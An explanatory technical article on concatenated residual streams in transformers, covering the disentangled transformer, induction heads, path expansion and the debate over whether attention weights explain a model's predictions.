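# Concatenated residual streams in transformers: the disentangled transformer in theory and design

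## How transformer layers share information by adding to one vector

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, as a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors layer by layer. Most large language models are transformers. In the standard design, the additive stream, each layer computes an output for each position from the current vectors and adds it to that position's vector. The vector's width, or number of coordinates, is the same at every layer, so everything the network has computed about a position must fit into that width. In a concatenated stream, each layer instead appends its output as new coordinates, so the vector grows with depth. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) formalized a small model of this kind, the disentangled transformer, and used it to prove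 what a two-layer network learns.

### Tokens and embeddings

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000. The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate per vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. With three tokens A, B and C, the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero, so each vector identifies its token unambiguously.

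One-hot vectors are as long as the vocabulary, and transformers usually compress them. If the vocabulary has size S and the network has width d, the network learns a d × S matrix E, called the token embedding. Multiplying E by a token's one-hot vector picks out one column of E, which is the vector for that token.

The network also needs to know the order of the tokens, because attention, the operation that moves information between positions, compares vectors by their contents and would otherwise ignore where they stand. The original solution is a second matrix P, the position embedding, with one column per position. Writing e(k) for the one-hot vector with its 1 in place k, and sᵢ for the token at position i, the vector that enters the first layer is

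hᵢ = E e(sᵢ) + P e(i)

The original transformer adds position vectors to token vectors before any layer runs. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, gave both kinds of vector the same width "so that the two can be summed".

Many current models no longer add position information to the stream. They use rotary embeddings instead, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. The models of Elhage and colleagues also kept position information out of the stream, by a different method. Nichani and colleagues start from the older form, which adds it to the stream.

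### One attention head

Stack the vectors of a sequence of length T as the rows of a matrix h, with T rows and d columns. An attention head has three learned matrices: a query matrix Q, a key matrix K and a value matrix V. It computes

R = softmax(mask(h Q Kᵀ hᵀ))

head(h) = R h Vᵀ

The first line determines where each position gets its information. Position i has a query, hᵢQ, and position j has a key, hⱼK. Their inner product is a score, and the higher the score, the more position i draws on position j. The mask replaces the score with minus infinity wherever j is later than i, so that a model predicting the next token cannot draw on tokens it has yet to predict. The softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each exponential by the row's total, which yields nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and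 a masked position gets exactly 0. The resulting matrix R is the attention pattern.

The second line determines what information moves. Row i of R h is a weighted average of the vectors at positions up to i, and V turns that average into the head's output. Practical implementations use two matrices, value and output, in place of this single V. Vaswani and colleagues also divide the scores by the square root of the key dimension, to keep the softmax out of the region where its gradients vanish. The formula above omits that constant because Q can absorb it. Q and K affect the result only through their product, so the disentangled transformer trains one merged matrix in place of the two.

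A layer runs several heads side by side and adds all their outputs to what was there before:

h ← h + head₁(h) + head₂(h) + …

The attention heads' results reach the stream as a sum, though textbook descriptions can suggest otherwise. The original transformer had a width of 512 and eight heads of 64 dimensions each, and Vaswani and colleagues describe the eight results as "concatenated" within the layer before a final matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results.

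Standard transformers also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and layer normalization. An MLP follows each attention step and processes every position separately, using two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. Its output is also added to the sum. To keep training stable, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the form that *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes as the current standard, each component normalizes the copy of the vector it takes as input, without normalizing the running sum itself.

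Most of the theory of concatenated streams is about attention-only models, which have no MLPs. This is a large omission, because Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The residual stream

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that carries each layer's results to later layers and does no processing of its own. They say a head "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by Q, K or V, since each of these matrices responds only to a limited set of directions, called a subspace. The head "writes" when it adds its output, which also lies in a subspace. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap. A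 head's output then stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

Because the residual stream is a sum, we can trace each part of it through the next linear step. If the vector is x + a + b, where x is the embedding and a and b are the outputs of two heads, then a later head with query matrix Q computes the query xQ + aQ + bQ, with one term for each source. Multiplying an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier layer's output.

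The same linearity makes the stream hard to inspect. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to compensate, the network behaves identically, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. The architecture doesn't mark which directions carry the token, the position or the result of an earlier head, so researchers have to find them. Nichani and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to study a disentangled model, along with the concern that added outputs may overlap and create a memory bottleneck.

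It is less clear how crowded the stream gets in a real model. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. They also report hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read. But they find that token embeddings in large models occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most of them free for other uses.

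Designers of recent models treat crowding as a practical problem. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the sum gives every update a weight of one, so each new update is smaller relative to the total so far. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) notes that a feature written early must compete with everything written after it, and replaces the single stream with four parallel ones, each of which is still a sum. In models with 25 billion parameters, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 50.9 to 54.7. Widening alone, without input-dependent control over how layers use the four streams, accounted for 1.6 points of the gain. In a smaller model, the first layer's output went from 2% to 14% of the input to the attention step at layer 15. This fits the idea that early information was getting lost, though extra width could help for other reasons.

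### How two added messages collide

Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a stream of width 2. Let the embedding of A be (1, 0) and that of B be (0, 1), and let position enter only through the queries and keys. A head in the first layer puts all its weight on the previous position and, with V equal to the identity matrix, adds the vector it finds there unchanged. The stream now holds:

- where B follows A, (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)
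- where A follows B, (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

These two opposite situations produce the same vector, so a later layer cannot distinguish them from this vector alone, however large the layer is. If the head had appended its output instead of adding it, the vectors would have been (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), with the current token in the first two coordinates and the previous token in the last two.

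Interference can also occur without a full collision. If V doubles the message, the four possible pairs give four different vectors: (3, 0) for A after A, (2, 1) for B after A, (1, 2) for A after B and (0, 3) for B after B. These vectors lie on a straight line. A single threshold in the middle of the line recovers the previous token, but no single threshold recovers the current token, because it alternates between A and B along the line. An MLP could recover it, but an attention head can only use queries and keys that are linear functions of the stream.

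Addition causes this problem only when the width is too small. With a width of 4, the head could write into two coordinates that the embedding leaves at zero, and the additive stream would hold exactly what the concatenated one holds. According to Yang and colleagues, people who construct transformers by hand for proofs usually do this when they don't need to keep the width small, so each layer adds only to coordinates that are still zero. Even a width of 2 is enough in this example if A and B are encoded as +1 and −1 and each message gets its own coordinate. A trained model with 50,000 tokens and many layers doesn't have enough width to keep its messages fully separate. At best, they can have nearly orthogonal directions, whose inner products are small but not zero, so some interference remains.

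### The induction head

The induction head, a well-studied circuit, depends on telling the current token from the previous one. In a sequence of the form A B … A, it predicts B by finding the earlier A and copying the token that followed. This works for any A and B, even in random sequences not seen in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that such circuits account for much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more context. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large models.

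The circuit needs two heads in successive layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a copy of the token before it. In the second, a matching head compares the current token at the last position with these copies. For the sequence C A B D A:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | C | A | B | D | A |
| Copy from the previous-token head | C | C | A | B | D |
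| Copy matches the final A | no | no | yes | no | no |

Position 1 has no predecessor, so the mask forces the head to copy the token already there. The matching head builds its query from the current token at position 5 and its keys from the copies. Its attention concentrates on position 3, and its value matrix carries over B, the current token there. Definitions differ when A has occurred several times. The version that Nichani and colleagues study averages over every token that followed A, so a token that came next three times out of four gets a probability of 3/4. Other definitions use only the token that followed the most recent earlier A.

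A single layer lacks the necessary information. Its score for positions 5 and 3 depends only on what those positions hold at the start, when position 3 holds B and its own place in the sequence but nothing about the A before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a proof. They consider sequences in which arbitrary bits alternate with filler symbols, one of the fillers is a question mark, and a second question mark comes at the end. The correct answer is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. In the proof, Alice knows the bits and Bob knows where the earlier question mark is. The output of a one-layer head at the final position is a ratio of two sums over positions, and each sum splits into a part that depends on Alice's bits and a part that depends on Bob's fillers. Alice can therefore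 condense her part into a few numbers per head and send them to Bob, who finishes the computation and learns whichever bit he needs. But a message from which Bob can recover any one of k bits must contain at least k bits. So the product of the number of heads, the embedding width and the bits of precision must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the length.

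The collision from the two-token example would break this circuit. On the sequence A B A, the stream after the first layer holds (1, 1) at position 2, where B follows A, and (1, 1) again at position 3, where A follows B. The keys at the two positions can then differ only by position. Whatever its matrices are, the matching head can favor one of them for its place in the sequence but not for the token before it, and it copies identical values from both. An additive transformer has to learn directions that keep the two messages apart during training. A concatenated transformer has these directions from the start, but its vector grows with every layer. This leaves open whether concatenation changes what the network can compute or how it learns, or only makes the same computation easier to see.

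## What a concatenated residual stream is

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) proposed the concatenated stream as part of a transformer that could be converted into readable Python code after training. Every attention head appends its result to each position's vector, so that the vector holds a fixed list of named variables, such as the token and the position, each in its own coordinates. Nichani and colleagues then gave the design the mathematical definition that most later theory uses.

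### The definition

Take an alphabet of S tokens, sequences of length T, and a network with m_ℓ heads in layer ℓ. The input vector at position t consists of two one-hot vectors side by side:

xₜ = [e(sₜ), e(t)]

The first S coordinates identify the token and the other T identify the position. There are no embedding matrices, and nothing adds the two vectors together. Stack the input vectors as the rows of a matrix h. Each head has one trained matrix, the merged attention matrix Ã, and computes

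R = softmax(mask(h Ã hᵀ))

head(h) = R h

The head has no value matrix, so its output at each position is a weighted average of complete vectors from that position and earlier ones. The layer then places the outputs of its heads next to what was there before:

h ← [h, head₁(h), head₂(h), …]

After the last layer, one output matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

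The width follows from these rules. It starts at S + T. Each head in layer ℓ appends as many coordinates as the stream already has, so

d₀ = S + T

d_ℓ = (1 + m_ℓ) · d_(ℓ−1)

The merged attention matrices grow too, since a head in layer ℓ needs d_(ℓ−1) rows and as many columns.

### One token's vector, block by block

Let the alphabet be A, B and C, so that S = 3, and let T = 4. With one head in each of two layers, the widths are 7, 14 and 28.

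Suppose the two heads form an induction head and the sequence is C A B A, so that the correct prediction is B.

At position 4 the vector starts as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), for token A at position 4. The first head, which looks one position back, copies the seven coordinates of position 3 and appends them. In the same step, position 3 receives a copy of position 2, so its 14 coordinates now stand for B, 3, A and 2. The second head attends to position 3, because the token there follows an A, and appends all 14. The final vector at position 4 has eight blocks:

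| Coordinates | Appended by | What the block holds | Value at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | input | current token | A |
| 4–7 | input | current position | 4 |
| 8–10 | layer 1 | token that the first head found | B |
| 11–14 | layer 1 | position where the first head found it | 3 |
| 15–17 | layer 2 | token that the second head found | B |
| 18–21 | layer 2 | position where the second head found it | 3 |
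| 22–24 | layer 2 | token that the first head had copied to that position | A |
| 25–28 | layer 2 | position that this copy came from | 2 |

An output matrix that uses only coordinates 15–17 predicts B. Both heads happened to fetch B from position 3. The first did so because position 3 comes just before position 4, and the second because B follows an A. The vector stores the two results in separate coordinates, so a later layer could use either one alone.

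In a trained network, a head usually spreads its weight over several positions. Suppose the first head at position 4 gave half its weight to position 1, which holds C, and half to position 2, which holds A. It would append (0.5, 0, 0.5) to the token block and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) to the position block. The position block is row 4 of the attention pattern R, because a weighted average of one-hot position vectors is the vector of weights. The token block gives the total weight on each token.

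This average loses information. If the sequence had started with A C instead of C A, the head would have appended the same seven numbers. Concatenation keeps the outputs of different heads apart, but it cannot separate the vectors that a single head has averaged.

### Appending equals adding after padding with zeros

Placing a vector y after a vector x gives the same result as padding both with zeros and adding them:

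[x, y] = [x, 0] + [0, y]

In the earlier two-token example, where B follows A, this gives (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). Friedman and colleagues point out this equivalence when they introduce the design.

The identity turns a whole concatenated network into an additive one. In the 28-coordinate example, the stream has width 28 from the start, with the input in coordinates 1–7 and zeros in the other 21. The first head's value matrix maps coordinates 1–7 to coordinates 8–14, and the second head's maps coordinates 1–14 to coordinates 15–28. Each head then adds its output to coordinates that are still zero, so the sum at every layer is the concatenated vector, padded with zeros to width 28.

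A concatenated transformer is therefore a wide additive transformer that writes each result to its own fixed set of coordinates. Nichani and colleagues also prove a converse, that a concatenated transformer can compute anything an attention-only additive transformer can.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the concatenated stream as equivalent to a very wide additive stream in which everything is almost orthogonal. The padding identity is stricter, because under it the contents of different blocks have an inner product of exactly zero.

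### Why the width multiplies with depth

As Nichani and colleagues define it, a head copies the entire stream, including everything earlier heads appended. One head per layer doubles the stream's width at every layer. With eight heads per layer, as in the original transformer, the width grows ninefold at every layer, so after six layers the vector is 9⁶ = 531,441 times as wide as the input.

The stream grows this way because it has separate coordinates for every route that information can take, including routes the network doesn't use. In the example, each pair of token and position blocks corresponds to one route from an input to position 4: through no head (coordinates 1–7), through the first head only (8–14), through the second only (15–21), or through the first and then the second (22–28). A layer with m heads multiplies the number of routes by 1 + m, since information can stay where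 it is or pass through any one of the heads.

Friedman and colleagues avoid the multiplication by having each head copy a single variable. Every variable in their basic design has the same number of possible values, k, and takes up k coordinates. A head has three selectors, called gates, each of which is a one-hot vector over the variables now in the stream. One gate picks the variable that serves as the query, another picks the key, and the third picks the value to copy. The head then appends one new variable of k coordinates, however wide the stream has become. Starting from the token and the position, a network with L layers of H heads ends with a width of

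(2 + L · H) · k

For the two-layer example, k must be at least 4 because there are four positions. With k = 4, the widths are 8, 12 and 16 instead of 7, 14 and 28. With six layers of eight heads each, the final width is 50k, compared with more than a million times k if every head copied everything.

The smaller vector is enough for an induction head, which needs only the token, the position, the previous token and the answer. However, if a head copies only the token from some position, its output does not tell later layers which position that was or what an earlier head had stored there. Training has to select the right variable for each head to copy, which makes part of the training problem discrete. Copying the whole stream postpones that choice, but the vector soon becomes too wide to use.

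With a large vocabulary, even the first layer needs many parameters. Nichani and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 10 tokens and 20 positions, whose residual stream has widths of 30, 60 and 120. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the input would have 51,000 coordinates, and the merged matrix of a single first-layer head would have about 2.6 billion entries.

### Simplifications that usually come with concatenation

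Papers on disentangled transformers rarely change only the residual stream. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) defines both an additive and a concatenated transformer. Besides its different stream, the concatenated model has no MLPs, a merged attention matrix, no separate value matrices and one-hot inputs. Neither model has layer normalization, which standard transformers have. Each of these changes is a separate design choice, and any of them could be the reason a concatenated model behaves differently from an ordinary one.

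Merging the query and key matrices does not change what a head can compute if both matrices are square, as they are in the additive model that Nichani and colleagues use for comparison. In practice, heads are narrower than the stream. In the original transformer, each head has width 64 and the stream has width 512, so a head's query and key matrices have 65,536 entries together. Their product has rank at most 64, so it can compare vectors along at most 64 independent directions. A merged matrix would have 262,144 entries and no such limit. Muşat and colleagues note that merged matrices are common in theoretical work but that practitioners do not use them because of the extra computation. Concatenation does not require merged matrices. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) defines a concatenated transformer in which every head has its own query,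 key and value matrices.

The value matrix can disappear because it acts on different dimensions of h from the attention pattern. R mixes positions and V mixes coordinates, so it makes no difference which comes first:

(R h) Vᵀ = R (h Vᵀ)

A head can therefore copy the raw vectors without applying V, because any later attention matrix or output matrix that uses the copied block can include V in its own weights. Nichani and colleagues describe this as absorbing the value matrices into the output matrix, though in a network with several layers the later attention matrices have to absorb them too.

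Linear matrices cannot absorb an MLP in this way, because an MLP is nonlinear. Leaving MLPs out therefore restricts the model in a way that merging the attention matrices does not. But a concatenated stream has room for them, since an MLP can append its output just as a head does. Friedman and colleagues include feed-forward layers that work as lookup tables: each takes a few variables from the stream and appends a new one.

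Layer normalization fits less well because it uses the mean and standard deviation of all coordinates, so the value in one block depends on the contents of every other block. It also breaks the padding identity. The input vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) has a mean of 2/7, but padding it to 28 coordinates lowers the mean to 1/14, and subtracting that mean makes the empty coordinates nonzero. Friedman et al. and Nichani et al. both leave out normalization.

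Concatenation and one-hot coding both produce orthogonal vectors, but concatenation separates different variables, such as the token from the position, while one-hot coding separates different values of the same variable, such as token A from token B. Muşat and colleagues use concatenation without one-hot coding. Their network has to give the label of an item after reading a list of items and labels, and in the experiments they draw the item, label and position vectors at random from a D-dimensional normal distribution. Each input places content next to position, so the input has width 2D, and the later widths are 4D and 8D. Content is always orthogonal to position, but two items in the content block are usually not quite orthogonal to each other. For larger vocabularies, Friedman and colleagues represent each word by several short one-hot vectors, which the network learns to assign, so two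 different words can share some of their coordinates.

Some papers also drop concatenation where they don't need it. After giving their general definition, Varre and colleagues prove their results for a simpler two-layer model. The first layer appends its heads' outputs to the stream, but the second layer's output replaces the stream, as in a standard transformer without a residual connection at that layer. The second head's value matrix is fixed to copy only the original token block. A model described as "disentangled" may therefore not satisfy all of Definition 3 of Nichani and colleagues.

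### Variants with relative positions

One-hot positions limit the network to a maximum length T, since position T + 1 has no coordinate. They also make the network learn the same relation separately for each pair of positions. For example, a previous-token head needs one large entry in its attention matrix for positions 2 and 1, another for 3 and 2, and so on to the end of the sequence.

Two papers from 2026 take position out of the input, so that the stream starts with the token's one-hot vector alone. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give each head one trained number per distance and add it to the attention score. A previous-token head then needs only a large number for distance 1. The width still grows by a factor of one plus the number of heads, but it no longer depends on the sequence length. With three tokens and one head in each of two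 layers, it goes from 3 to 6 to 12. If the first layer has one head for each of the last n distances, the vector after that layer is

[token i, token i−1, token i−2, …, token i−n]

and each block has a fixed meaning, such as "the token two places back".

This version can express fewer attention patterns. With one-hot positions, a head can attend one step back from position 3 and two steps back from position 4. A head that scores positions by distance alone cannot, because both distances are available from both positions, and the distance with the higher score gets more attention from each.

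Removing the position blocks also removes the record of where each head attended. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, put such a record back. Their heads average, along with each copied vector, a second vector of width d_R that depends only on the distance. If the second vector is one-hot, with a coordinate for each distance of interest, the head's output includes the weight it gave to each of those distances. For H_ℓ heads in layer ℓ, the width follows

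d_ℓ = d_(ℓ−1) + H_ℓ · (d_(ℓ−1) + d_R)

With three tokens, one head per layer and d_R = 2, the widths are 3, 8 and 18. In the paper's task, the network must estimate how strongly each distance influences the next token. The first layer computes these estimates as attention weights, and later layers can read them only through the extra coordinates.

### Three designs that are easy to mistake for it

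Ordinary transformers also concatenate, but only the outputs of the heads within a layer. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, call this "concatenation aggregation". Each of H heads produces a vector 1/H as wide as the stream, and the layer adds the joined vector to the stream. With a width of 12 and three heads, each head produces 4 numbers, the joined vector has 12, and the stream still has 12 after the addition. A three-head layer of the disentangled transformer would widen the same stream to 48. In the ordinary transformer, the head outputs stay separate only until the addition, which mixes each one with earlier results in the same coordinates.

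DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, uses what its developers call disentangled attention (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). It represents each word by a content vector and a separate vector for its position relative to another word. The attention score could then have four parts: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A disentangled transformer's first-layer score splits in the same way, because its attention matrix has one block for each pairing of token and position. Unlike a disentangled transformer, DeBERTa averages only the content vectors in its attention, and its hidden vectors have the same width at every layer, with no separate coordinates for each layer's results.

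They also differ in which parts of the score they use. He and colleagues leave out the position-to-position term because it adds little information when positions are relative. In the two-layer example with one-hot positions, the previous-token head uses only that term. The name will probably keep causing confusion, since DeBERTa is still widely used. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers often build on it for reward models, which score the outputs of other models, and for classifiers that work without task-specific examples.

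DenseNet, an image-recognition network, is the most similar of the three because its layers append their outputs. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, designed it as an alternative to residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, as standard transformers do. They argued that summation may impede information flow. A DenseNet layer takes all the feature maps (grids of numbers that record where a visual pattern occurs) from the layers before it and appends k new ones. If the network starts with k₀ maps, layer ℓ receives k₀ + k(ℓ − 1), so its input grows linearly with depth, as in the design of Friedman and colleagues.

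DenseNet was designed to make training easier and use fewer parameters, and its feature maps have no assigned meanings like "previous token". On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a 100-layer DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters had an error rate of 4.51%, compared with 4.62% for a 1,001-layer residual network with 10.2 million parameters. Concatenation can therefore work in deep networks if each layer appends little. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of appending, because this DenseNet also mixes its feature maps and halves their number between groups of layers. After this compression, the results of individual layers no longer have their own coordinates.

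## What attention weights show when layer outputs are kept apart

We can write the output of a concatenated transformer as a sum with one term for each path that information takes through the layers. Each term contains an attention pattern and a block of the output matrix, and we need both to tell how much an input token contributed. Attention weights are easy to display and researchers often treat them as explanations, so it matters how much we can learn from them without the output matrix.

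### Four paths through two layers

Take a disentangled transformer with two layers of one head each. X is the input, with one row per position, and R₁ and R₂ are the attention patterns of the two heads. After the first layer the stream is

h₁ = [X, R₁X]

The second head averages the rows of this whole stream and appends R₂h₁, which is [R₂X, R₂R₁X]. The final stream is therefore

h₂ = [X, R₁X, R₂X, R₂R₁X]

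The product R₂R₁ is itself an attention pattern, since its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1. Its (i, j) entry sums over every two-step path from j to i, where the first head moves information from j to some position k and the second moves it from k to i. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head.

If we split the output matrix W into four blocks of columns, one for each part of the stream, the output is

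output = X W₁ᵀ + R₁X W₂ᵀ + R₂X W₃ᵀ + R₂R₁X W₄ᵀ

An additive transformer has the same four paths. Let E hold the token and position embeddings, V₁ and V₂ the heads' value matrices, and W the output matrix. Multiplying everything out, which Elhage and colleagues call path expansion, gives the same sum with

W₁ = W E

W₂ = W V₁ E

W₃ = W V₂ E

W₄ = W V₂ V₁ E

In the additive model, the stream holds only the sum of the four terms, and the matrices that set the other three weights also determine the fourth. If both value matrices are the identity, all four blocks are equal, and the network cannot use one path without the others. To keep R₁X and R₂X but drop R₂R₁X, the first head can write in directions that V₂ maps to zero, but this requires spare width. The concatenated model can drop the same term by setting W₄ to zero.

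The second head's attention scores also split into four terms, because the query and the key can each come from X or from R₁X. An induction head uses the term that compares a query from X with a key from R₁X. The first head can therefore affect the output either by supplying content that the output matrix uses or by changing where the second head attends.

### One attention weight carries two messages

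When an induction head processes the sequence A B A, position 1 receives a copy of its own A, so it would match the final A too. In this simplified example, the second head uses the position block to exclude position 1, so the last position puts all of its second-layer attention on position 2, which holds B.

The final stream at position 3 contains:

| Path | Token | Position it came from | Prediction if the output matrix uses only this path |
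|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 3 | A |
| R₁X | B | 2 | B |
| R₂X | B | 2 | B |
| R₂R₁X | A | 1 | A |

A single second-layer attention weight, from position 3 to position 2, produced the last two rows. It carried both B, the token at position 2, and the A that the first head had already copied there. The network predicts B because of position 2 if W₃ is the only nonzero block, and A because of position 1 if W₄ is the only one. If both blocks are zero, the weight has no effect on the output. The attention patterns are identical in all of these networks, so we cannot determine from them which token influenced the prediction.

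In the networks that Nichani and colleagues trained, only the part of the output matrix that uses the token in R₂X became large. A large second-layer attention weight in these networks therefore does mean that the token at that position is contributing to the prediction, but we know this from the output matrix, not from the attention weight alone.

Elhage and colleagues found something similar in a small additive model trained on text. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model repeatedly with those patterns while limiting how many heads information could pass through. Paths through two heads, the counterpart of R₂R₁X, had a small marginal effect on the loss. They suspect that such paths matter more in larger models, since the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two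 back, perhaps because two previous-token heads in a row already have the same effect.

### Contributions are exact only while the patterns stay fixed

For given attention patterns, the four-path sum is an exact account of the output. Write xⱼ for row j of X. Input position j adds the following vector of scores to the output at position i:

cᵢⱼ = Iᵢⱼ W₁xⱼ + (R₁)ᵢⱼ W₂xⱼ + (R₂)ᵢⱼ W₃xⱼ + (R₂R₁)ᵢⱼ W₄xⱼ

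Here I is the identity matrix. Summing these vectors over all j gives the complete output. The same holds for an attention-only additive model without normalization, since its output is linear in the input tokens once we fix the attention patterns.

Changing a token is different because the attention patterns depend on the tokens. Suppose W₃ selects the token in R₂X, the other blocks are zero, and the heads work as before, with very large scores for matches. If no position matches, the second head attends equally to positions 2 and 3.

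| Sequence | Attention from position 3 to positions 1, 2 and 3 | Actual output | Output with the patterns of A B A frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A | 0, 1, 0 | B | B |
| A C A | 0, 1, 0 | C | C |
| C B A | 0, ½, ½ | half B, half A | B |
| A B C | 0, ½, ½ | half B, half C | B |

With the patterns frozen, only position 2 contributes, and replacing its token has exactly the effect calculated from the sum. Positions 1 and 3 contribute nothing, yet replacing either token halves the weight on B, because these tokens determine where the head attends and the sum is calculated with attention held fixed.

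Gradient-based methods can also miss this effect. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so a small change to the key barely changes the attention. These methods would then assign little importance to the first A, although the prediction depends on it. Finding the effect requires replacing the token and running the network again.

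### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known challenge to reading attention weights as explanations concerned recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models in which a bidirectional LSTM processes text word by word in both directions and computes a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors. The attention weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when the word is left out. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the average rank correlation with gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

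Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised these correlations to 0.65 and 0.66. Some of the rise comes from the method, because Jain and Wallace computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, and if the vectors do not mix words, such a gradient is proportional to the word's attention weight. But keeping words separate also raised the agreement between attention and the effect of leaving words out by about 0.375 on average, even though that test lets the attention change. The four-path sum suggests this is because a weight on a position is informative about the word there only to the extent that the vector at that position still represents that word.

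Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and found them easily. For a negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" with essentially no effect on the output. They concluded that neither set of weights could be *the* explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this second test. Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights directly, one example at a time, whereas a trained model computes them with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Finding other weights that produce the same output also doesn't show that the original weights explain nothing. Some of the tasks were poor tests because learned attention barely improved the results. On the hockey and baseball posts, it scored 0.942, against 0.934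 for uniform attention.

For a fairer comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. They then gave the resulting weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, that network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with uniform ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On an anemia task, however, the alternative weights did just as well.

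A two-layer transformer can produce Jain and Wallace's effect exactly. If every position in the first layer attends only to position 1, all rows of R₁ are identical. Averaging identical rows gives the same row, so R₂R₁ equals R₁ whatever R₂ is. If the output matrix uses only R₂R₁X, changing the second layer's attention does not change the output. We therefore can't infer token influence from the second-layer weights in this network, though we can learn a great deal about it from the weights in the networks of Nichani and colleagues. Whether attention explains a prediction depends on the rest of the network, so a general verdict for or against it is hard to defend. Attention also varies with training choices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) found in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* that the way a model parameterizes its matrices can change how sharply it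 attends, even at a similar training loss.

### Estimating influence from attention in ordinary transformers

Several methods try to turn attention weights into estimates of token influence, and the four-path sum makes their assumptions visible. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which averages each layer's pattern with the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, then multiplies the layers together. For two layers this gives

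(½I + ½R₂)(½I + ½R₁) = ¼(I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁)

Rollout therefore gives the four paths equal weight. For the last position of A B A, it assigns ¼ to position 1, ½ to position 2 and ¼ to position 3, regardless of the output matrix. In the network that uses only R₂X, the exact contributions of these positions are 0, 1 and 0.

Rollout with equal weights can still be better than looking at one layer's attention alone. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and measured each token's importance by blanking it out. Raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this measure in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last, after the layers had mixed information from different tokens. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. In a pretrained language model used to classify sentiment, however, neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation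 above 0.13 with gradient-based importance.

Another option is to learn the weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one coefficient per attention head by removing random sets of tokens and measuring how the model's output changes. The weighted attention patterns estimate the effect of removing tokens from new examples about as reliably as methods that repeat the removals for each example, with much less computation. Plain averaging over heads and layers was often quite inaccurate. Attention patterns therefore contain usable information about influence, but in this case extracting it required interventions on the model.

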